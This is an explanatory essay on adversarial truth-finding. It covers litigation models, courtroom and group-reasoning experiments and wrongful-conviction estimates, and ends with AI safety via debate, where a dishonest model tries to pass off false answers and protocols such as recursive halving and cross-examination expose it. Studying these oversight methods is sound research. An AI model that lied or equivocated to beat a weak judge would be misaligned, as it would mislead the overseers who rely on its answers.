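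Suppose a litigant has evidence that would raise the judge's belief in his case from 40% to 50%. Presenting it is expensive enough that he would do so for a gain of ten percentage points, but no less. If an opponent joins the case, the litigant, whose own evidence leads him to think 50% is right, expects the opponent's evidence to move the judge part of the way there on average, even if he stays silent. If he expects the judge to reach 44% that way, his own evidence would add only six points, so he withholds it. The judge gains the opponent's evidence but loses some of the litigant's, and may be worse off overall.

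If hiding evidence costs money instead, the effect is reversed, and adding a rival makes each side reveal more, which always helps the judge. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million that American regulators fined Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A party that hides evidence despite such a penalty does so because the judge, hearing nothing, thinks better of its case than the evidence would justify. The party expects a rival's evidence to bring the judge closer to the truth, so it gains less by hiding its own. If neither hiding nor revealing evidence costs anything, each party reveals just what it would have revealed alone, and the judge benefits from hearing both.

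Costs do even more harm when they are unequal. In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, if the plaintiff pays three times as much per flip as the defendant, the jury's estimate of the odds falls to a third of what it should be. With a true *p* of 60%, the jury arrives at about 33% and finds for the wrong side, even though it makes no new mistakes compared with the equal-cost case. A poor litigant may also run out of money. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials reach any given standard of justice at a lower social cost. But the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigation, so an inquisitorial system, in which the state controls that spending, may still be better.

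### What happens when the judge cannot weigh the evidence

Froeb and Kobayashi's jurors were prejudiced, but they weighed new evidence correctly, so evidence could outweigh their prejudice. Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino objected in 2000 that a biased jury might instead misjudge the evidence itself. As Botelho explains, Farmer and Pecorino let the bias multiply the evidence instead of adding to it, and also let the jury's perception of arguments depend on their scale. With these changes, the contest no longer removed the bias and sometimes made it worse.

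Suppose, for example, that jurors count each of the defendant's tails twice. This raises the value of an extra tail to the defendant and of an extra head to the plaintiff by the same proportion, so the two sides still show heads and tails in the true ratio. Nothing offsets the double counting, and when *p* is 60% the jury estimates it at about 43%. More evidence of the same kind would not help, because the jury would miscount that too.

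A judge may also fail to recognise a refutation, as Plato's doctor found with his jury of children. Lipman and Seppi's result depends on the judge seeing that the repair bill contradicts the salesman's claim. If the bill lists a replaced heat exchanger and the customer doesn't know what that is, the salesman can call it routine maintenance. The rival has then revealed the decisive fact without changing the customer's mind.

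### Conditions to check in a real contest

A contest that meets all of the following conditions should favour the true side. One that fails a condition may still do so. For example, a sufficiently sceptical judge can sometimes reach the truth even when only one side argues.

1. Somebody taking part has the decisive evidence, or can find it and has a reason to look.
2. The judge can check the evidence, and a false claim is harder or more expensive to support than a true one.
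3. For each important fact, at least one side would gain by revealing it and could do so without the other's cooperation.
4. Both sides can afford to search about equally hard, and revealing evidence costs them less than hiding it.
5. When one side leaves something out, either its rival can supply it or the judge knows enough to count the silence against that side.
6. The judge can recognise a refutation, and doesn't consistently give one side's evidence too much weight.

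## How well do courts, public debates and arguing groups find the truth?

A trial meets some of the conditions that favour the true side, but often not others. Researchers have studied simulated trials, where they control the facts, and records of real trials, where they seldom know who was right.

### Trials in the laboratory

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments comparing adversarial procedure with inquisitorial procedure, where the court itself investigates. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys. In the imaginary case, Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down, and the question was whether this was self-defence. The students bought facts about the case,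 and each new fact cost more than the last. Some students worked for a client and earned more if he won. The experimenters told the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

The partisans searched harder only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their client, they bought about 26 facts on average, while students serving the court bought about 20. When half or more of the facts were favourable, the two groups did not reliably differ. The partisans also passed on almost nothing that hurt their client, whereas the students serving the court passed on roughly the same mix of favourable and unfavourable facts they had found.

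This extra effort can make a weak case look stronger than it is. When two partisans faced each other, those with 25% of the facts in their favour bought 27.5 facts on average, and those with 75% bought 17. If each had shown the judge every favourable fact and nothing else, about seven facts would have supported the weak side and 13 the strong one. A judge who counted them would have put the weak side's share at 35% instead of the true 25%. In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, selective searching leaves the jury with the right ratio. Here the students with the weaker case searched too much for that to happen, or their opponents searched too little.

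Thibaut and Walker also tested whether opposed presenters protect a case from a prejudiced judge. They read half of their participants a series of cases in which conduct like the defendant's had usually been unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 short facts, 25 for each side, either from one presenter or from two opposed ones. The prejudice had less effect on people who heard two presenters, according to Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975). Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners are more critical of a presenter they expect to be biased. The experiment measured resistance to prejudice but could not measure accuracy, because the evidence was evenly balanced and there was no correct verdict.

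Thibaut and Walker concluded that the Anglo-American system was superior. Diamond and Zeisel objected that the experiments exaggerated the difference between the two systems, because lawyers in continental Europe also oppose each other and can question witnesses after the judge. The students in the experiments worked hardest when their case was weak, but each had only one case, and Diamond and Zeisel doubted that a real lawyer with many clients would do the same. Students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure.

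Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) came closer to measuring accuracy, using disputes in which one party deserved to lose and a hidden fact would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the questioning and a referee only listened, while in the inquisitorial version the referee asked the questions. When only the party in the wrong knew anything about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial procedure brought it out more often and produced more accurate decisions. The adversarial procedure did better when the party in the right had a clue about the fact and so knew what to ask.

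Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked separately at disputes in which the fact never came out. Shin's model predicts that the adversarial procedure will do better in such cases, because the judge can hold a party's silence against him, but the experiment found the opposite. Referees in the adversarial version tended to divide the money equally, which suggests that they did not infer from silence what Shin's arbitrator would.

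People can also do better than the models predict. In *Nothing but the Truth?* (2008), Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins had two experts with opposed interests advise jurors who could not check the advice. In theory the jurors should have learned nothing, but the experts told the truth often enough to improve the jurors' decisions. The decisions improved further when the experts faced a penalty for lying or a chance that someone would verify their statements.

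### The same charge with a different lawyer

Real trials seldom allow such comparisons, because defendants with different lawyers usually differ in other ways too. Philadelphia was an exception. From 1993, the city assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared outcomes for 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

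The public defenders were salaried, worked in pairs and had investigators. The county paid an appointed lawyer a flat $2,000 to prepare a case for trial. In federal murder cases where the death penalty was possible but prosecutors did not seek it, the median preparation time was 436 hours. An appointed lawyer in Philadelphia who prepared for that long would have earned less than $5 an hour.

Courts gave life sentences to 26.2% of the defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers and 19.5% of those first assigned to public defenders. This gap understates the effect of the lawyer, because many defendants later changed lawyers. By the formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59% of the defendants first assigned to them and 16% of the others. Anderson and Heaton therefore divided the difference in outcomes by the difference between these two shares. After adjusting for the defendants'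 records and charges, they estimated that having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62%.

The effect on murder convictions is less certain. The estimated reduction was 11 points, or 19%, but it was statistically significant in only one of three models, and not after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. There was no clear difference in how often defendants were convicted of at least one charge. Public defenders' clients were 21 points more likely to plead guilty, so they may have avoided life sentences partly by accepting a lesser charge.

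Random assignment made the two groups of defendants similar in what they had done. If the estimate for life sentences is right, at least 16 in every 100 defendants would have received one with one type of lawyer but not with the other, so their sentences depended on something other than the crime. We can't tell from the study which lawyers brought the result closer to the truth. Public defenders may have spared people sentences they didn't deserve, or won lenient sentences for people who deserved worse. But the study does show how much a contest can depend on whether one side can afford to prepare.

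### How often are convictions wrong?

Nobody can directly measure how many convicted people are innocent, because a court that knew they were innocent would not have convicted them. Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American convictions at 0.027%, a figure obtained by dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. This method counts every undiscovered mistake as a correct verdict.

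*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) studied death sentences because lawyers and courts re-examine them much more thoroughly than other convictions. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004, 117 were exonerated, or 1.6%. But most people eventually leave death row, usually because a court reduces their sentence to life in prison, and the search for mistakes then largely stops. Prisoners who had left were about an eighth as likely to be exonerated as those who remained.

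Gross and colleagues therefore estimated what share of defendants sentenced to death would have been exonerated if all of them had remained under threat of execution. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. The estimate was 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). They consider it conservative, because some innocent prisoners never prove their innocence. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%.

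Almost all of these convictions followed a jury trial, so at least one in 25 was wrong despite a contest of arguments. That error rate alone is weak evidence of how good the contest was. If 96% of defendants were guilty, a court that convicted everyone without a hearing would also be wrong 4% of the time. To calculate the truth advantage, we would also need to know how many guilty people juries acquitted. Gross and colleagues warn that their figure does not apply to other crimes, and about 95% of American felony convictions come from guilty pleas, without a trial.

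Other legal systems convict innocent people too. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) reports that a registry founded in 2024 had recorded 144 exonerations in European countries outside the United Kingdom by May 2026. The American registry has more than 3,800, but we can't tell from this difference which system makes fewer mistakes, because the American registry is older and European courts release much less information.

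The causes of known mistakes are more informative. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* presents American figures in which 65% of exonerations involved perjury or a false accusation, 62% involved official misconduct, and 28% involved an inadequate defence. Many cases had several causes. According to Schneider and colleagues, the most common form of misconduct was concealing evidence that would have helped the defendant. Even an excellent defence lawyer can't use evidence he doesn't know about, and the losing side in Block's experiment had the same problem.

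### Groups that argue among themselves

A group can also argue without a judge until its members agree. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think human reasoning evolved for this setting. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they present the argumentative theory of reasoning, arguing that the main function of reasoning is to produce persuasive arguments and evaluate those of others.

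The theory offers an explanation for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what we already believe. This bias is a serious problem for someone thinking alone, but in a group whose members disagree, each can look for arguments on one side and leave the others to find the faults. Mercier and Sperber also expect people to be lazy about their own arguments and demanding about other people's. Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked people to solve logic problems and give arguments for their answers, then showed them one of their own arguments as if somebody else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones.

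The best-known evidence about groups comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test it? Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

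In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave 143 students a puzzle of this kind. Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. If 9% of students can solve the puzzle alone, only about 40% of such groups should include anyone who can. Some groups therefore seem to have worked out the answer together instead of adopting it from a member who already knew it, although 32 students are too few to measure the individual rate precisely.

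In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups do well simply by following whoever seems most confident. In one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes either way. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't, Paul is looking at her, and he is married.

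Many people who read an argument for the right answer changed their minds, even though nothing in it showed how confident its author was. Hardly anyone who read an argument for a wrong answer accepted that answer. In the groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when another member was more confident. Many of those who had changed their minds could then solve a similar problem alone, so they had understood the argument and not just given in.

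These experiments support Mercier and Sperber's account of how people reason, but they can't show why reasoning evolved. They also used problems whose answers a person can prove in a few sentences.

### When one correct person is enough

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades studying when a correct minority prevails. He found that much depends on demonstrability, or how easily someone with the right answer can show the others that it is right. In *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) set out four requirements for demonstrability. The group must agree on a system for settling the question, such as the rules of algebra. It must have enough information. Members who are wrong must understand enough to recognise the right answer when it is proposed. The member who is right must have the ability, time and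 motivation to demonstrate it.

Mathematics problems usually meet these requirements, and one correct member is generally enough for the group to solve them. On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, a correct member usually needs support from at least one other member. On matters of taste or judgment, the majority tends to win.

Juries often resemble the last kind of group. Jurors deciding whether a witness is honest have no check equivalent to turning over the 7. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported in *The American Jury* (1966) that the verdict matched the first-ballot majority in about nine cases out of ten. This doesn't show that deliberation failed, since the majority may usually have been right.

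Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, looked for similar patterns in groups of language models. Four models of different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, criticised each other's answers and then revised their own, for four rounds. Their accuracy rose overall and their scores moved closer together. This did not happen when they received irrelevant text instead of criticism, or when each model revised its answers alone. Groups of four copies of the same model did not improve either, and some became less accurate. This fits the argumentative theory, since identical models are likely to make the same mistakes and so have less to correct in one another.

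Pecher also read the discussions of ten questions closely. Answers that followed valid criticism were right about 90% of the time, and those that followed invalid criticism about 53% of the time. Some of this difference must come from the questions themselves, because easier questions produce both better criticism and better answers. Majorities that agreed on a wrong answer often persuaded members that had started with the right one. The models also made no progress on what exactly the Queen says to her mirror in Disney's *Snow White*. That question has a definite answer, but without access to the film, a model that has the right line can't prove it to the others. The group therefore lacks the information that Laughlin and Ellis require.

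### Opponents who mean it and opponents who don't

If disagreement helps a group, the group could appoint someone to disagree. When the Catholic Church considered whether to declare someone a saint, it long appointed an official, called the devil's advocate, to argue against it. Mill would have preferred a sincere opponent.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that included someone who sincerely disagreed with the majority with groups that included someone told to play devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions to the problem they were discussing than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's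 advocate could lead people to think of further reasons for their original view.

One explanation is that someone playing devil's advocate can't be persuaded and takes no risk by disagreeing, so the others feel free to dismiss him. But the experiments measured how well people thought about a problem, not whether they discovered which side was right. A devil's advocate may still be useful if he finds a document that nobody else would have looked for, because the document is genuine whatever he believes.

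Assigned advocates also come to favor their own side. Law students in a moot court competition still overrated their side's case at the end, after a median of more than 30 hours of work over several weeks (Zev Eigen and Yair Listokin, cited in Spamann 2024). Spamann found a similar bias in law students who had only just been assigned a side of a legal question. An assigned opponent may therefore come to believe what he argues. This could make him more persuasive, but it also makes his confidence a poor guide to the strength of his case.

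### The marketplace of ideas

Public debate has no fixed participants and no final verdict. Its defenders often compare it to a market. In a 1919 Supreme Court dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Lawyers and judges have since invoked a "marketplace of ideas" to argue that governments should leave speech alone, because true ideas will drive out false ones.

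In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), Alvin Goldman and James Cox examined this argument and pointed out that economic theory doesn't imply that truth will be the most popular product. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market is efficient at giving people what they want and are willing to pay for. Publishers have a reason to supply accurate news if people want it, but if people prefer stories that entertain them or confirm their opinions, a perfectly competitive market will supply those.

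A defender of the market could reply that people usually do want the truth when a mistake would hurt them. This is plausible for weather forecasts, because anyone who plans a picnic will soon find out whether the forecast was right. It is less plausible for a voter's opinion about trade policy, because one vote is unlikely to change the policy and the voter may never learn what the alternative would have done. Goldman and Cox's criticism also doesn't imply that censors would do better, since officials may care even less about the truth than readers do.

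Some evidence suggests that false claims have an advantage over true ones in at least one forum for public debate. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checking organisations had investigated. False stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be passed on, and people, rather than automated accounts, were mainly responsible for the difference. The false stories were also more novel, which may be why people shared them. However, people sometimes share a story without believing it, and fact-checkers investigate only a small and unusual selection of stories. The study also did not measure what people concluded after hearing both sides.

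### Agreeing on the test in advance

Groups discussing logic problems succeeded because anyone who followed the winning argument could check it, and no member was hiding anything the others needed. Courts are most likely to fail when one side conceals evidence or can't afford to look for it, and public debates are most likely to fail when the audience has little reason to check what it hears. Scientists can usually check each other's evidence, but they can also explain away results they don't like. In adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, rival scientists try to prevent this by agreeing, before anyone collects data, on an experiment and on what each of their theories predicts.

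The Cogitate Consortium (2025) used this method in *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness*, published in *Nature*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely the parts of a system are connected, and in humans it probably arises mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and approved the predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments.

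The researchers showed faces, objects and letters to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three techniques. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. The integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay active and synchronised with each other for as long as the picture was visible.

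Some of each theory's predictions were right and others were wrong. As integrated information theory predicted, activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture was shown, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation that the theory also required. The front of the brain carried some information about what people saw, but less than the workspace theory implied, and the second burst was mostly missing. A judge who had to pick one theory would have had to overlook its failed predictions. The experiment could provide evidence against both theories because it tested each one's predictions separately.

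The dispute continued because supporters of each theory argued that the failed predictions did not necessarily refute it. But they had approved the predictions beforehand, so other scientists can see which results each theory now has to explain.

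## How is AI debate meant to make honesty the winning strategy?

The groups that solved Wason's card puzzle could follow the whole winning argument. Irving and colleagues designed AI debate for arguments too long for a judge to follow in full, such as a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The judge hears only a small part of the argument, and competition between the debaters is supposed to ensure that it is the part that matters.

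### The rules of the game

The 2018 paper "AI safety via debate" proposes giving two copies of an AI model the same question and having each state an answer. The copies then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true, useful information. The winner is rewarded and the loser is penalized equally, and over many games the model learns to win. Training a model against copies of itself, called self-play, had already produced programs that played the board game Go better than any human.

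The analogy behind the proposal also comes from Go. An amateur can't tell whether a champion program's move is good. But if a second copy of the program plays against it until the game ends, the amateur can count the score.

Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they say only experiments can confirm this for any particular setting. If the assumption holds, a copy of the model that gives a false answer is likely to lose to an equally able copy that exposes it. The best way to win is then to give true answers and defend them well, even for a model with no other reason to be honest. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters usually assign opposing answers, though, to see whether the true one wins.

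The rules are meant to make lying hard by letting the challenger choose where to attack. A debater wins by exposing one flaw in its opponent's case, however good the rest of that case is. In human debating competitions, by contrast, speakers lose marks for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. AI debaters also have to stand by what they have said. If a debater recommends Alaska for a vacation, then switches to Hawaii after its opponent argues for Bali, it should lose.

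### One wrong number among 1,024

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The true total is 51,300, but one debater, the claimant, says it is 51,307. The other, the challenger, says this is wrong.

The claimant must now give the sum of each half of the list. It says 25,600 for the first half and 25,707 for the second, and the judge checks that these add up to 51,307. Because the total is false, at least one of the two sums must be false. The challenger has added up the numbers and knows the second half comes to only 25,700, so it names that half. The claimant then splits those 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and gives a sum for each, and the challenger again names a false one. After ten halvings, one number is left. The claimant has said it is 50, but the judge looks at the list and sees 43.

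It doesn't matter where the claimant puts the error, or whether it is spread over many numbers, because whenever a sum is wrong, at least one of its two parts is wrong too. If the claimant had given correct sums throughout, a dishonest challenger would have had to challenge a correct half every time, and the judge would have found that the last number matched the claimant's. The honest player therefore wins as either claimant or challenger.

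The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. If the claimant had instead written out a list with one false entry, a judge who checked a single entry at random would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

One honest challenger is enough, because the judge doesn't count supporters or give credit for true statements. Even if a thousand other debaters vouched for 51,307, the 43 would still refute it. The judge also doesn't need to know beforehand which debater is honest. But the challenger does have to know which half is wrong, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater can locate the flaw in practice.

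### What a perfect debate could decide

Irving and colleagues generalised this idea using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as efficient.

If one agent presents a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can settle problems in the class called NP, such as whether a sudoku has a solution. If a second agent may reply, the judge can settle whether any proposal survives every possible objection. Each further statement adds another layer to the question: is there a first move such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a second move that works, and so on? Irving and colleagues' theorem covers debates in which the number of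 statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question:

*For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.*

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if doing so takes exponential time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge could not examine every possible game but can watch two perfect players play one.

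The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move, and that the judge applies its rule without error. It shows that an honest winning strategy exists, but not that training would find it. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it as a reason to hope that a weak judge need not limit how much useful information we can get from a strong model.

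### The image experiment

Language models were too weak in 2018 to test the idea in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image-recognition program trained to identify a digit from a few of its inked pixels, chosen at random. The debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could lie about a pixel. The debaters were search programs that tried thousands of possible continuations before each move.

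| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar uncommitted | Honest side wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the judge chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. This version is the fairest comparison with random pixels, and debate improved accuracy by 11.5 points with four pixels and by 15 with six. Making the liar name its digit in advance raised accuracy further, by more than 11.5 points with four pixels and by almost 15 with six. Part of this further gain may have come from the judge having only two digits to choose between. But the test was also made harder for the honest debater, because the researchers tried all nine possible lies on each picture and counted it as a loss if any of them worked.

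Irving and colleagues describe one game in which the liar tried to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing the curve at the bottom. The honest debater responded by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink. Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture usually contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that support a lie.

When the committed liar did win, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would have needed to show a blank spot where an 8 has ink, which the rules did not allow. An honest debater may therefore lose if the rules exclude the kind of evidence that would prove its claim.

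The researchers also played an informal game in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each player could say anything but reveal only one pixel. If the honest player pointed out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, and the honest player would reply that a blade of grass should also be green just above or below that spot. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game but did not test this formally.

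### Holding a debater to one story

A liar who cannot change its digit can still be vague. Suppose the 512th number in the list is 7. The claimant could give one sum for the numbers "up to the 512th" and another for the numbers "from the 512th", counting the 7 in both. This gives the same false total of 51,307. Whichever sum the challenger attacks, the claimant says that it includes the 512th number and is correct.

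Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination in 2020 to deal with problems like this. The challenger can question separate copies of the claimant that cannot communicate. It might ask one copy whether the 512th number belongs to the first half and another whether it belongs to the second. If both say yes, the challenger shows the judge the contradiction. If the copies agree on which half it belongs to, the sum for the other half is wrong. Researchers can easily do this with a language model by deleting the earlier messages before asking the question.

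In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check. But this result also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

That reliance is a serious weakness. If the honest side needs an impossible amount of computation to win, the theorem gives a real model no reason to be honest. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules for debate that avoid this problem. Under these rules, the honest debater wins with little more computation than doing the task properly would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

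Their main example is an AI system that drafts a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but paying experts to read every draft during training would be far too expensive. In the simplest protocol, the claimant writes out every step of its work, the challenger names one step it considers wrong, and a human checks only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is. The debaters also have to predict, without asking, what a human would say about each step.

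The protocol covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem because it applies only to work that people could check by reading the complete record, however tedious that would be.

People also disagree about many questions, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add a protocol in which the claimant states, for each step, the probability that a human would say yes. The debaters then choose yes or no at random, with that probability of yes, and go on to the next step. At any step, the challenger can object that the stated probability is wrong. The judge then puts that step to human raters many times and checks whether the share of yes answers is close enough to the stated probability. If nobody objects, the result of the last step is the answer.

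Suppose the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The claimant leaves out one study and states a 75% probability that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. The challenger objects, so the raters read the study. The claimant wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

In a simulation that involves chance, a liar who could choose the chance events might pick a series that are individually believable but together lead to a very improbable outcome. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open. Having each debater supply half of the random number, without seeing the other's half, fixes it because neither can control the result.

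The protocol guarantees that the judge reaches the right answer at least 60% of the time. The debaters can raise this rate by repeating the debate. If each of 101 independent debates had a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, the majority verdict would have about a 98% chance of being right.

The guarantee holds only if small errors do not add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*. If the probability of every human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K* times that amount. Suppose a contract passes only if raters approve all 1,000 clauses. It passes 37% of the time if each clause has a 99.9% chance of approval, but only 14% of the time if each has a 99.8% chance. A liar could change the result by misstating every probability by a tenth of a percentage point, and the judge would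 need a huge number of ratings to detect a difference that small in any one clause.

The number of human answers required grows with the square of *K*. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million answers to settle a single objection, because the claimant's figure must be accurate to within a sixth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this number doesn't increase with the length of the task, but not that so many answers would be practical to collect.

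### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate a judge must look at. They define the debate query complexity of a problem, or DQC, as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect, in the question and the transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly. Their main theorem is

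PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}

Here *f* is a yes-or-no problem, *n* is the length of the question in bits, and O(log *n*) means at most some constant times the logarithm of *n*. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by allowing the judge a hint of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of the same length. So if an efficient judge can decide a problem by debate, it can do so by reading only a tiny part of the debate.

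To do this, the claimant writes out the whole calculation the judge would have done on the transcript, and the challenger names one faulty step. The judge then reads the step's number, its result and its two inputs. Naming one of about a million steps takes 20 bits, and the result and inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits in total.

A judge can't do much better. Each bit it reads can at most double the number of places it might look next, so if every bit of the question could affect the answer, it needs to read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits. The paper gives "around 20 queries" as enough for any such question, however hard, but the theorem allows a constant multiple of that. For example, if the judge's calculation took *n*² steps, this method would require about 43 bits.

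Either number is very small. But the theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes mistakes. Reading one bit is also much easier than deciding whether a clause in a contract is fair.

### Could the judge manage without an opponent?

When a problem has a mathematical definition, the judge may not need a second debater. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted machine can convince an efficient judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by answering the judge's questions. His proof relies on knowing exactly how the calculation works, so it does not apply when some steps depend on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a formula. Adding a second debater removes this limitation.

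Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. They show that a single model with no opponent is enough if the result is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change it.

Suppose a result depends on 1,000 human answers and would change only if more than 5% of them did. To report a false result, a model must then falsify more than 50 answers. A judge who checks 100 answers at random has less than a 1% chance of missing every false one. Chen and colleagues' protocols are more complicated, partly because one answer can determine the next question.

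Spot checks do not work if a single answer can change the result, as in the contract that needs approval for every clause. The judge would have to check every answer, and other researchers have proved that no single-model method can avoid this in general. An opponent is most valuable here because it can point to the one false answer among thousands.

### When the debate is too short

If the debaters in the first example had stopped after five halvings, the judge would have had to add up 32 numbers or guess. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied what happens when a debate ends before the debaters have made every relevant argument. In their model, each argument reveals one fact about the world, and neither debater can lie about it. The judge weighs the revealed facts correctly but does not consider why the debaters chose them.

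If each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact on its own, the judge reaches the right verdict. With one turn too few, the verdict can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its cables are sound, and they all are. The honest debater has ten turns and shows that ten cables are sound, while its opponent says nothing relevant. If the judge initially gave each cable a 1% chance of being sound, it will still be 99% sure that the bridge is unsafe.

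A cleverer judge would notice that the opponent never pointed to a broken cable. The rules of the halving game have the same effect, since the claimant could say that all 11 cables are sound and the challenger would have to name one that isn't. Kovařík and Carey's model does not allow general claims like this, though they consider such claims critical to the success of debate. Their result is therefore best understood as a warning about debates where nobody can make such a claim or hold an opponent to it.

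Short debates can also favour the side with the strongest individual arguments, even if the other side has more evidence in total. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. The false side has one argument that multiplies the odds in its favour by 20, and the true side has ten independent arguments that each double the odds the other way. If both sides can present everything, the judge ends up 98% sure of the truth. If each side can present at most three arguments, the judge ends up only 29% sure of it. In Kovařík and Carey's analysis, a short debate about independent evidence comes close to the right answer when the evidence left out on each side is about equally strong, or when the importance of further arguments shrinks quickly enough.

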